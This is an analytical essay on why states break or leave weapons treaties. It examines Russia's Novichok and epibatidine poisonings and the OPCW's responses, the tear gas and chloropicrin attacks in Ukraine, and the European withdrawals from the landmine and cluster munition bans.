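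The samples had been smuggled out of Russia, according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), and Russian officials called the findings "necro-propaganda". Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations* (2026) reports that Russia's representative at the OPCW rejected "absurd insinuations" and said his country was ready for a discussion among experts.

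The evidence about the 2024 death is thinner than the evidence from Salisbury. The five governments relied on their own laboratories, and their statement gives the conclusion without the data. Identifying the poison as epibatidine also does little to establish who made it. Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, thinks an ordinary chemistry laboratory probably produced it. The case against Russia depends on Navalny having been in prison, where the state controlled who could reach him. If the samples are genuine, that is persuasive, because a prisoner in Russia would not be exposed to a frog poison by accident. Germany (2026) went further and told the OPCW that the death revealed a second undeclared chemical weapons programme, but a single poisoning with something an ordinary laboratory can make is not enough to show that.

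### New entries, questions and sanctions

After Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to Schedule 1, the strictest of the convention's lists. The OPCW's Executive Council agreed in January 2019. Russia objected that April, which forced a vote of all the parties, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC*. Four entries were added by the end of the year. Meduza (2020) reports that Russia suggested some of them, although it said it had never made Novichoks. Parties must declare listed chemicals and accept inspections, but the poisonings were already illegal without the listing. The new entries also could not cover the whole family of more than a hundred related compounds, and the agent soon found in Navalny's samples was not listed.

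In October 2021, 45 states also asked Russia what it had done to investigate the Navalny poisoning. They used Article IX, which lets any party ask another to explain a doubt about its compliance and gives it ten days to answer. Meier and Kelle (2021), two arms control researchers, point out that this was mild, because the 45 suggested only that Russia might have failed to enforce the ban within its own borders, not that it had used a chemical weapon. That left Russia room to blame rogue officials. Russia replied two days later with 235 pages of correspondence, press articles and conspiracy theories, and set a deadline for Germany, France and Sweden to answer its own questions.

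The five European governments moved to the next stage in March 2026 by sending their questions about epibatidine through the Executive Council. Russia answered within days. France was still writing to the Council about the request in May, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), so the reply had evidently not settled the matter. The procedure guarantees an answer, but not a truthful one. The later stages lead to a group of experts, then to a special conference of the parties, and finally to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

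The heavier penalties came from governments acting outside the convention. After Salisbury, 28 countries expelled 153 Russian diplomats, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry report published* (2025), and British prosecutors charged the three suspects, whom Russia refuses to extradite. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian institutes and the Federal Security Service over Navalny's 2020 poisoning. Britain sanctioned the entire GRU when Hughes published his report. If the attributions are correct, the 2018 expulsions and the 2021 American sanctions did not stop Russia from using poison again. However, both attacks on Navalny took place inside Russia, where foreign police could not operate.

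Syria lost its vote at the OPCW, but Russia has not. FDD (2026) complained that by February 2026 members had made statements, kept Russia from co-chairing the Executive Council and asked for clarification, but had not begun a formal investigation. Russia has a veto in the Security Council but not at the OPCW, so the veto cannot explain this. One difference between the cases is that the OPCW's investigators had officially blamed Syria for attacks, while their mandate to name culprits did not extend to Russia. Another is Russia's importance to the convention. Meier and Kelle feared that Russia might threaten to leave if its rift with the OPCW grew.

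### Why no state demanded a challenge inspection

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention could have tested Russia's denials by demanding a challenge inspection, but no state has ever demanded one. Article IX allows these inspections at any site, declared or not, and requires the inspected state to let the team in. Managers may screen off parts of the site, but inspectors can still question its staff.

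The main reason is that the search would probably fail. The negotiators designed these inspections to find factories and stockpiles, but a small laboratory can make enough nerve agent for an assassination, and its staff can then clean away the evidence. Soon after the Salisbury attack, Zanders warned in The Trench's *Novichok and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that Britain would need very precise information about where the agent had been made or stored. A failed search would embarrass the accuser and help Russia claim it was innocent.

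Britain may have had that information. In April 2018 an unnamed security source told The Times that British intelligence had located the laboratory with a "high degree of confidence", according to The Moscow Times (2018). But knowing the building would not tell inspectors which bench or drain still held traces. In RFE/RL's *In Aftermath Of Navalny Poisoning, Chemical-Weapons Group Tiptoes Toward Unprecedented Step*, Koblentz said that using any such intelligence to direct inspectors might expose its source. He also thought that by 2021 the Russians had had plenty of time to clean up.

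These are good reasons for caution in each case, and together they mean Russia has never had to fear the convention's strongest means of verification. The epibatidine case seems unlikely to change that. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reports that Blum expects an inspection would find nothing there either.

### What Russia stood to lose by obeying

Skripal posed no military threat. Russia had already punished him and then released him in a deal it thought worthwhile. Putin complained later in 2018 that Skripal had kept advising foreign intelligence services, which may have been a motive for trying to kill him, but a retired spy's advice is hardly a danger to the state. Navalny is a harder case because security stakes include a government's survival in power and he was its best-known opponent, although by 2024 he was already in a Russian prison.

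Even if the government had badly wanted both men dead, it could have obeyed the convention by using a gun instead of poison. By complying, Russia would therefore have lost only whatever advantage a banned chemical had over other methods. Zanders thinks that advantage is negligible, since nerve agents are harder to use than ordinary weapons and often fail. Novichok failed to kill Skripal in 2018 and Navalny in 2020, and the one person who died of it, Sturgess, was not an intended target.

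A death by poison, unlike one by a bullet, may pass for illness, which could explain the choice of poison in both attacks on Navalny. Foreign laboratories identified the poisons only because he reached Berlin alive in 2020 and because someone smuggled out samples after his death. Concealment is a poor explanation for Salisbury, where British doctors and chemists were bound to examine the victims. Hughes argues that Russia accepted that it would be blamed, and that the attack was a public demonstration of its power, since professionals could have staged an accident.

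If Hughes is right, the ban may even have made the nerve agent more attractive, because using a weapon that nearly every government has renounced shows more contempt for limits than a shooting does. He does not go that far, and nobody outside the Russian leadership knows why it chose Novichok. But on any of these explanations, Russia broke an equal rule for a small gain, which is strong evidence against the claim that states break fair rules only for grave security needs.

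Russia's continued denials are only weak support for Franck's theory. A state that cared what others thought of the rule would deny breaking it, but Russia also had practical reasons to lie, because exposure harmed its interests. The denials were also careless. Hughes suspects that nobody involved expected people to believe the tourists' story, and that its purpose was to put a formal denial on record. In these disputes, Russia accuses Western governments of using the OPCW for geopolitical ends, which is a complaint about how others apply the ban, not a claim that the ban itself is unfair.

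## Russia's use of tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

Besides poisoning individuals, Russia is accused of using chemicals against soldiers throughout its war in Ukraine. Ukraine had counted more than 14,000 cases by November 2026. Few of these attacks kill anyone, and many reportedly involve tear gas, which Russian police may lawfully use at home. The evidence is very good for a handful of attacks but weak for most of the others.

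### Why an army may not use what the police may

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a chemical can be a riot control agent only if it is not listed in any of the treaty's schedules, and states must declare the agents they hold for policing. Even a mild agent counts as a chemical weapon if an army uses it as a method of warfare (OPCW, 2025).

The ban makes sense because soldiers and police use tear gas for different purposes. Police use it to disperse a crowd, ideally without shooting anyone. According to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), Western intelligence services found that Russian forces use it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then fire on them. The gas itself does little lasting harm, but it makes soldiers easier to kill with other weapons. Using it also risks escalation, because soldiers who smell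 gas cannot immediately tell whether it is an irritant or something deadlier. In the First World War, armies tried irritants before they turned to chlorine.

Chloropicrin is a choking agent from the First World War that is now used in farming. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 3, which excludes it from the definition of a riot control agent. Farmers may still use it, because the general purpose criterion applies to it as it does to chlorine. Using either chloropicrin or tear gas in a trench is illegal, but a government has fewer excuses for having chloropicrin, whereas it can say that its tear gas is for policing. Chloropicrin is also more dangerous. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) warns that it can kill at high concentrations in enclosed spaces, which would include dugouts.

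Irritants are useful against entrenched troops because trenches and dugouts stop bullets and shell fragments but do not keep out gas. The US State Department, quoted in Reuters' *Ukraine war*, thought Russia was probably trying to "dislodge Ukrainian forces from fortified positions". The timing of the attacks is consistent with this aim. Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW said in its March 2026 *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine* that such attacks were not widespread in 2022. They increased as Russia failed to win quickly, and again after its forces received a new gas grenade, the RG-Vo, at the end of 2023.

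### Ukraine's count

Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a running total of Russian attacks with munitions that contain hazardous chemicals. The total was 4,600 in November 2024, according to FDD (2024), more than 9,905 by the end of June 2025, and more than 12,500 by March 2026.

The total is weak evidence about any single attack. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that the "overwhelming majority" of cases involved munitions of unspecified types, so in most cases nobody had identified the weapon. Soldiers under fire can mistake smoke or the fumes of an explosion for gas, and the ministry has an interest in reporting a high number. The total must also leave out some real attacks.

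Judging by the casualty figures, the chemicals seem to have been mostly mild. Ukrinform's *Ukraine presents to OPCW evidence of Russia's gross violations* reports that by February 2025 Ukraine had recorded 6,900 cases, and that more than 2,100 servicemen had gone to hospital with symptoms, of whom three died. Even an irritant can be lethal in some conditions, but a nerve agent would have killed far more of the people it reached.

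Ukraine's totals also suggest that the attacks have become less frequent. Ukraine recorded 844 in one month around the start of 2025, but between March and November 2026 its total rose by about 200 a month. Russia may have used less gas, or Ukraine may have recorded a smaller share of the attacks.

Russian state media provide better evidence that the practice exists, though not of its scale. In May 2024 a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today presented footage of Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian troops, as United Kingdom (2024) pointed out at the OPCW. A year earlier, Meduza had reported a similar story from a Kremlin-backed news channel. These outlets had no reason to invent evidence against their own army. A British minister quoted in UK Defence Journal's *UK addresses Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* refers to Russia's "public admission" that it uses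 riot control agents on the battlefield. If he means broadcasts like these, "admission" is too strong, because the Russian government denies using the agents.

### The findings on chloropicrin

On 1 May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin in Ukraine. In July 2025, two Dutch intelligence services and Germany's foreign intelligence service said they could confirm this. Reuters' *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025) reports that Peter Reesink, the head of Dutch military intelligence, said his service had observed it in its own investigations. Reuters could not independently verify that either side had used banned chemicals.

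Outsiders have to take the American, German and Dutch findings largely on trust. Germany and the Netherlands obtained their evidence together, so their statements count as one finding. All three governments support Ukraine, but they also have a lot to lose by being wrong. The American accusation came more than a year before the European one, which makes a shared mistake less likely.

The OPCW's laboratories have reported only tear gas in samples from the front, although they also tested for the chemicals on the convention's schedules. This is only weak evidence against the intelligence services' claim that Russia has used chloropicrin, because the samples came from just five attacks, all with tear gas grenades, and chloropicrin could have been used elsewhere.

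### What the laboratories found

On 7 May 2024 the OPCW said that the information it had from both Russia and Ukraine was "insufficiently substantiated". It added that neither country had officially asked it to investigate, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. Ukraine then asked for help with specific attacks from which it had samples. The OPCW sent teams three times and published reports in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025, covering five attacks near the villages of Illinka and Mariivka in the Dnipropetrovsk region.

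The first took place near Illinka on 20 September 2024. OPCW (2024) describes how five border guards heard a drone and then an object landing in their trench. About ten minutes later, one of them went to look and found a silver canister marked "RG-Vo" in Cyrillic. He noticed a pungent smell and left at once. His eyes watered for about five minutes, and his nose was blocked for about twenty.

Ukrainian investigators collected the canister and some soil two days later. The OPCW's team received the sealed samples elsewhere in Ukraine and did not visit the trench. It checked when and where the investigators took their photographs and videos, looked at witnesses' phone messages about the grenade, and interviewed four people with no Ukrainian officials in the room. Two laboratories separately found the tear gas CS in the grenade and in the stained soil beside it.

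These checks make it very unlikely that anyone tampered with the samples after the investigators collected them. They do not show who dropped the grenade. According to Rozei (2025), in *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, OPCW staff later said their mandate was to establish whether the grenades had been found on the front line, not where they came from. The second report, on three attacks in October 2024, has the same limit. Laboratories found CS in all four grenades.

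The third report comes closest to identifying the attacker. On 28 February 2025 a Ukrainian guard near Mariivka intercepted the video signal of an approaching drone. OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) says that he recognised the power lines across the Dnieper between his post and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia holds. His commander shot at the drone from about 30 metres. It came down and burned, and guards found two gas grenades with the wreckage. Both contained CS, and the drone's frame had a trace of it. The OPCW does not say who flew the drone, but if the guards' account is accurate, it is hard to see who except Russian troops would have flown tear gas at a Ukrainian post from that direction.

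### The national report on Illinka

In a 79-page report in November 2026, Ukraine's own investigators concluded that Russian forces had used a small commercial drone, a Mavic 3, to drop the grenade in the attack of 20 September 2024. The OPCW circulated the report to all parties on Ukraine's behalf. The investigators' main new evidence was a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) cites the Associated Press as saying that no earlier investigation had linked the use of CS in Ukraine to the Russian military.

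The report investigates only this attack. The investigators did not examine the 14,000 cases in the running total, though some newspapers reported that figure as the report's finding.

Ukraine alone made the finding against Russia. The OPCW gave technical assistance and judged that the Ukrainians had collected samples, examined digital evidence and kept track of both in line with OPCW standards.

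On 19 November Ukrainian prosecutors named a suspect, Colonel Petr Popov, who commands Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades near the two villages between September 2024 and January 2025. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) stresses that Popov has not been convicted and that Ukraine may never be able to bring him to court.

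### Russia's denials and counter-accusations

Russia denies using banned munitions and has disputed the evidence at each stage. In November 2024, shortly before the OPCW's first report, it wrote to the organisation, claiming that the investigation confirmed only Ukrainian use of riot control agents against Russians. However, the grenade described in that report had landed in a Ukrainian trench. In March 2025, Russia complained of "discrepancies" in the second report and questioned whether the samples had been properly tracked. After the third, its diplomats told the state news agency TASS that the OPCW's reports on Ukraine had no real basis.

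*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed the national report rests on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The video in the post connects the grenade to Russian forces, and outsiders will find it hard to check if the channel no longer exists. The OPCW's approval of Ukraine's methods does not prove that the video is genuine. Without the video, the evidence would still include a Russian-made grenade, consistent witnesses and a drone near a front line where Russian troops were about eight kilometres away. That is a reasonable case against Russia, though not a strong one against any particular unit.

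Russia also accuses Ukraine of breaking the ban. A briefing by the Russian Ministry of Defence (2024) lists three main kinds of case:

- a chemical resembling BZ, an incapacitating agent on Schedule 2, which it says was in a cache in the occupied city of Melitopol in September 2023;
- American-made CS grenades, which it says Ukraine used against Russian positions in December 2023;
- smoke shells fired at Sudzha in Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, which it calls chemical weapons in disguise.

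More recently, Russia's foreign ministry said that the security service had found a Ukrainian cache of explosives containing chloropicrin, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s chemical weapons use in Ukraine now “large-scale,” intelligence shows* (2025). Ukraine says its forces do not use riot control agents.

The charge about smoke is the weakest, because armies may lawfully use smoke to hide their movements. The claim about CS grenades is more plausible, since both sides are fighting entrenched soldiers, but no independent laboratory is known to have confirmed it. Russia blames the OPCW for the lack of confirmation. *Постпред РФ при ОЗХО упрекнул Украину в нарушении конвенции о запрете химоружия* (Kazakov, 2026) reports that Tarabrin has accused the OPCW of delaying a visit by its experts to Russia. If Russia offers samples and witnesses on the terms Ukraine accepted, the OPCW should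 examine them.

Proof of Ukrainian use would not excuse Russia, because one party's violation does not release another from the convention. Russian diplomats have consistently denied the attacks and have not claimed a right to reply in kind.

### Sanctions, a lost seat and a joint statement

The United States has sanctioned Russia over chloropicrin and tear gas, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch and German Intelligence Say Russia Increasingly Uses Chemical Weapons in Ukraine* (2025). Britain sanctioned the Russian army's chemical defence troops, their commander Igor Kirillov and two of their laboratories, Chemistry World reports. Russia was already under much larger sanctions over the invasion, so these probably added little pressure.

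Russia has lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, which handles compliance questions between the annual conferences. The Dutch defence minister had called for its exclusion in July 2025. On 24 November 2026, Russia failed to win election for the fourth time in a row. Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to Ukrainian diplomats cited in Pressorg24's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*. The defeat is embarrassing for Moscow and makes it harder for Russia to influence the Council's decisions, but Russia keeps its vote at the conference.

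Tarabrin responded that states with common military and political interests now hold more than a third of the Council's seats and can change how the convention works (Telyashev, 2026, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*). He objected to who applies the rules, but did not say that the ban on tear gas treats Russia unfairly.

The day after the vote, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called for an "immediate cessation" of the use of toxic chemicals and riot control agents as a method of warfare in Ukraine. They also wanted the OPCW's own mechanisms to identify the perpetrators (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*). Most of the convention's parties did not sign. A joint statement from the November 2024 conference had 59 signatories. The lower number does not prove that support has fallen, since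 different officials may have drafted and circulated the two texts, but the later statement did not attract more signatures even though the case was better documented by then.

### Whether the OPCW can name the attacker

The OPCW probably has the legal power to do what the 34 countries ask. When the parties created its attribution team in June 2018, they gave it a standing mandate only for Syria. But paragraph 20 of the same decision, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), allows the OPCW's head to provide experts to help identify those responsible if a party investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory asks for them.

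*Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that this lets Ukraine request the attribution team without another vote. Russia could not block the request, because the OPCW's head would decide on it. A separate mission would not first have to establish that an attack took place, as it must under the Syrian mandate.

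Paragraph 20 describes giving expertise to a state that is running its own investigation, which could mean that the state, rather than the OPCW, would announce the result. The national report on Illinka came about in roughly this way. But paragraph 19 refers to the "added value" of an independent investigation by the OPCW's staff, which supports RUSI's reading. Ukraine and its allies could test which reading is right by explicitly asking for a finding in the OPCW's own name.

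RUSI describes several other ways to investigate. A state other than Ukraine could demand a challenge inspection on Ukrainian territory, but inspectors could hardly work on the front line without a ceasefire. Ukraine could request a formal investigation of alleged use. Inspectors might then supervise the sampling remotely, as they did by satellite link in Libya in 2018. The OPCW's head could also set up a fact-finding mission like the one for Syria, which could examine many attacks together and so would suit thousands of allegations better than reports on one grenade at a time.

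The practical obstacles are now larger than the legal ones. Investigators would have to trace a drone to a military unit without access to Russian territory, documents or soldiers. The OPCW is also short of money. After a finding against Russia, any heavy penalty would again have to come from governments acting on their own.

### Why Russia breaks the ban for so little

Russia's use of tear gas in Ukraine is evidence that governments sometimes break rules that apply equally to all states even when their security does not badly require it. Russia can fight Ukraine without tear gas because it has artillery, missiles and bombs, and a successful gas attack might only let it capture a trench.

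Nobody has shown that irritants changed the course of a major battle, though thousands of small gains may add up. The stakes may also have been high, since Putin's government has risked a great deal on the war. But Russia was already fighting with far more destructive weapons, and if it had been desperate enough to ignore the ban, it would also have had a reason to use deadlier chemicals.

Ease of use and weak penalties explain more of Russia's conduct. Tear gas grenades are cheap, the Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to keep such agents for policing, and Russian units already had drones to carry them. The gas gives an immediate advantage to an officer whose men would otherwise have to storm a dugout. The penalties fall on his government, which was already under heavy sanctions and could expect only slightly more. It is less clear how far up the chain of command the decision went.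 *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (Korczynski, 2026), by Germany's deputy envoy to the OPCW, alleges that the attacks have their own logistics, instructions and official backing. The issue of a new grenade to the troops supports the claim about logistics. Even if commanders at the front made most of the choices, their superiors had years to stop them.

Several reasons could explain why Russia has not used nerve agents on the battlefield. It destroyed its declared stockpile, so it may not have enough. Nerve agents could also endanger Russian soldiers advancing over the same ground. Above all, mass deaths from gas might bring Western governments further into the war and alienate countries that have stayed neutral. Assad may have kept to chlorine after 2017 for a similar reason.

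Moral revulsion may also play a part, but the Russian leadership probably does not feel much of it if it approved the use of Novichok in an English city. The record suggests that some Russians regard tear gas as barely a violation. The Russia Today reporter evidently saw no reason to hide footage that contradicted his country's diplomats. Police everywhere use tear gas, so it is easy to think of it as less than a chemical weapon, even though the convention clearly classes it as one when it is used in war.

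Chloropicrin does not fit that explanation, since no police force uses it for crowd control. If the Dutch, German and American findings are right, Russia has already gone beyond tear gas to a choking agent. Other states have responded with more sanctions and have continued to deny Russia a Council seat.

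## European withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munition bans

Between March 2025 and February 2026, five of Russia's neighbours openly left weapons bans they had supported, whereas the Soviet Union, Syria and Russia had stayed in the treaties they broke. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. Lithuania also left the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many smaller explosives.

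### Equal rules without the largest armies

The landmine ban, usually called the Ottawa Treaty, covers mines that a person sets off but not mines meant for vehicles. Each party promises "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer the banned mines. It must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its minefields within ten, and it cannot opt out of any clause by attaching a reservation.

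These rules are the same for every party, but the most powerful states, the United States, Russia and China, never joined either ban. UN talks on mines had worked by consensus, which allowed the states that used mines most to block a ban. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift newsletter, 2026) describes how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty, and 122 of them did so in December 1997. A similar coalition concluded the cluster munition ban in Dublin in 2008.

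The negotiators of the nuclear treaty kept the great powers in by granting them privileges, while the Ottawa negotiators could offer every country the same terms because they went ahead without the great powers. For a long time their absence did little harm. Parties destroyed more than 55 million mines, and according to Global Rift, even the major states outside the treaty largely avoided using the weapon. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and mined large parts of it.

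### The withdrawals and the reasons for them

The UN's treaty register, United Nations' *Chapter XXVI Disarmament*, and the governments' own notices give these dates:

| State | Ban | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmines | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Landmines | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
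| Lithuania | Landmines | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania was the first state to leave the cluster munition ban. It had never made, stockpiled or used the weapons, and had urged other countries to give them up. In its notice, which the United Nations circulated as *Lithuania* (2024), the government said it had signed early in the hope that every state in the region would follow its example. Instead, Russia invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely there. The government also argued that newer cluster munitions leave fewer unexploded bomblets, which may be true but is unrelated to Russia's actions.

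Poland and the three Baltic states announced on 18 March 2025 that they intended to leave the landmine ban, twelve days after Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition ban took effect (Kyiv Independent, *Poland, Baltics to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*). Finland followed. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

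The governments explained their withdrawals in notices to the other parties. Finland wrote that it had to be ready for long and large-scale war (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025). Estonia called its withdrawal a "limited and proportionate response" to an acute threat (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Latvia, which had finished destroying its mines in 2010, argued that nothing else could replace what mines add to its defences (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Lithuania gave the most military detail, in the instrument it sent to the Security Council (United Nations, 2025). It wrote that mines would slow an invading army, strengthen lines of physical barriers and wear down enemy soldiers psychologically.

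Some of the five withdrawing states are already preparing to make landmines. Finland plans to build a million, as Newdick (2026) reports in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*. Poland and Finland together plan to make millions, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

### A rule that did not bind Russia

Poland made the argument about Russia most plainly, in a notice circulated by the United Nations (*Poland*, 2025). It argued that staying in the treaty would put it at a "grave disadvantage", because hostile states could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Lithuania added that membership had not protected Ukraine, since Russia laid mines there anyway.

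The five states objected that the landmine ban restrained them but not the one state they feared. This is a complaint about fairness as well as danger, but it differs from the complaint that states make about the nuclear treaty, because none of the five said that the landmine ban favoured some parties over others.

The timing suggests that the danger mattered more than the unfairness. Russia was already outside the treaty when Finland and Poland joined in 2012, and the Baltic states had accepted the same imbalance since the early 2000s. These countries decided it was intolerable only after Russia had shown it would invade a neighbour.

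The five countries have also stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though Russia, also a party, has used tear gas against Ukrainian troops. An army that obeys a ban is at much the same disadvantage whether its enemy breaks the ban or never joined it. The most likely reason the five treat the two bans differently is that their generals want mines and have little use for gas. That fits Zanders' view that governments readily give up weapons they do not think they need.

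The military benefit of anti-personnel mines is uncertain. All five withdrawing states could already lay anti-vehicle mines, so they gain a way to stop soldiers on foot, including those sent to clear a path for tanks. Norway also borders Russia and has signalled that it will stay in the treaty, according to Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*. Its border is far shorter than Finland's, so its choice does not prove the others wrong, but the Russian threat evidently does not force every neighbour to leave.

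### What the critics replied

When Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition ban took effect, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected to the weapons and to the example that leaving sets. It warned that many of the bomblets fail to explode on impact and endanger civilians long afterwards (ICRC, 2025). In *Reneging on cluster munitions ban endangers civilian lives and erodes IHL*, it added that withdrawing from any treaty of humanitarian law "tears at the fabric of international law".

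Campaigners also disputed the military case. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* quotes the director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, who said that mines "will do nothing to help against Russia" and accused officials of playing political games. The claim about mines is too strong, because Russia's own minefields badly slowed Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, although anti-vehicle mines were partly responsible.

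The campaigners' argument about the victims is stronger. Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 per cent of them civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lithuania has promised to fence, mark and record its minefields and to start clearing them as soon as active fighting stops. An army can do this fairly well along a border prepared in peacetime, but much less well while retreating.

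Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that at least 22 other parties to the landmine ban expressed concern. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* (2025) mentions that many tried to persuade Lithuania to change its mind. The demining charity MAG acknowledged that the Baltic states had legitimate fears and asked them to keep to the landmine ban's norms after leaving it. None of these critics could say that the five withdrawing states had broken the ban, and Human Rights Watch itself called the withdrawals "harmful, albeit lawful".

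### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the landmine ban in the same way because it was at war. A withdrawal normally takes effect six months after notice, but if the state is at war at that point, it takes effect only when the war ends. So on 18 July 2025 Ukraine sent the UN a one-sentence notice, circulated in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), that it had suspended the treaty as of the day before.

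Ukraine's foreign ministry, explaining the decision to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention, said that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor an advantage. It said the treaty had left Ukraine in an "unequal and unjust situation" that restricted its right to defend itself (Ukrinform, *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention*).

The treaty has no clause on suspension, so Ukraine relied on the Vienna Convention of 1969, which sets out the general law of treaties. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, reviews the possible grounds for suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). The other parties have not consented. Russia cannot have committed a material breach of a treaty it never joined. The war has made compliance difficult for Ukraine but not impossible. The remaining ground, which Ukraine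 invoked, is a fundamental change of circumstances.

Human Rights Watch holds that this ground does not cover armed conflict. Kolb is less sure, and thinks Ukraine could argue that it joined on the unspoken condition that it would never be at a disadvantage against a state outside the treaty that was willing to use mines. But no international tribunal has accepted a plea of changed circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force. Even a good plea would not take effect at once, because Ukraine would first have to involve the other parties. Kolb concludes that the treaty still binds Ukraine. The parties reached the same view in December 2025, when their meeting "affirmed that the Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to Mine Action Review.

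The parties were right, because a ban on using a weapon does little if governments can suspend it when a war starts. A campaigner quoted in Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* called suspension a "back door" out of wartime obligations. But because of the clause that keeps a state bound during a war, a government that wants to be free to lay mines in one has to leave in peacetime, as the five did, before it knows whether it will need them. Kolb worries that other states may now hesitate to join such treaties.

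Ukraine was not entirely open either. UN News (2025) reported indications that its forces had used mines in 2024–2025, some apparently dropped by drones. If so, Ukraine was probably breaking the treaty before it announced the suspension.

### What other parties learn from exit and from concealment

A lawful withdrawal gives the other parties six months' warning and a statement of reasons. They can try to change the government's mind and plan for a neighbour that will soon have the weapon. They also have little reason to doubt the state's other promises, because it acted as it said it would. The other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had no such warning from the Soviet Union while they planned their own defences, and they have had little reason to trust Russia's assurances since.

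Leaving a treaty openly, however, can harm a rule's reputation more than breaking it secretly. A government that denies using gas concedes that using gas is wrong. Poland and Finland have argued publicly that a responsible state may need a weapon that most countries consider indecent, and other governments can use the same argument. Lithuania's departure from the cluster munition ban may have made it easier for the others to leave the landmine ban a few months later, but it is hard to know because the same war was pushing all of them to leave. So far, withdrawals have not become widespread. The landmine ban still has 162 parties, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined while the five were leaving.

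Whether secret violation or open withdrawal does more damage depends on the treaty's purpose. States gave up biological weapons partly because they believed their rivals were doing the same, so secretly keeping an arsenal while remaining in the treaty is worse than openly leaving it. The landmine ban exists mainly to protect civilians. Finland's safety never depended on Poland giving up landmines, and the withdrawals most endanger people who may one day live beside the new minefields.

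Ukraine's suspension was open, like a withdrawal, but unlawful. Because Ukraine had stated its claim publicly, the other parties could reject it at an ordinary meeting, without the laboratories and sealed samples that investigators needed to examine a tear gas grenade. But the claim threatened the treaty more than withdrawals such as Poland's, which left the rule intact for the remaining parties. Ukraine's argument, if accepted, would have let any party at war set the rule aside and remain a member.

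### Why the violators did not withdraw

The states that violated the biological and chemical conventions could also have withdrawn lawfully. Article XIII of the biological convention requires three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and Article XVI of the chemical convention requires 90 days. A withdrawing state must cite extraordinary events, but it decides for itself whether they are serious enough. Neither clause delays withdrawal during a war, as the landmine ban does, so a state can leave these conventions faster.

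Syria could therefore have given notice of withdrawal from the Chemical Weapons Convention during its civil war, but it would have gained little. Withdrawing would have revived the threat of American air strikes, which Syria had joined to avert, and Security Council Resolution 2118 would still have required it to give up its chemical weapons.

The Soviet government wanted both the convention and the weapons. Withdrawal would have warned the United States, possibly revived the American programme that Nixon had closed, and damaged Brezhnev's relations with the West. Nothing had changed to justify leaving either, since the leadership had approved the new programme before signing the convention.

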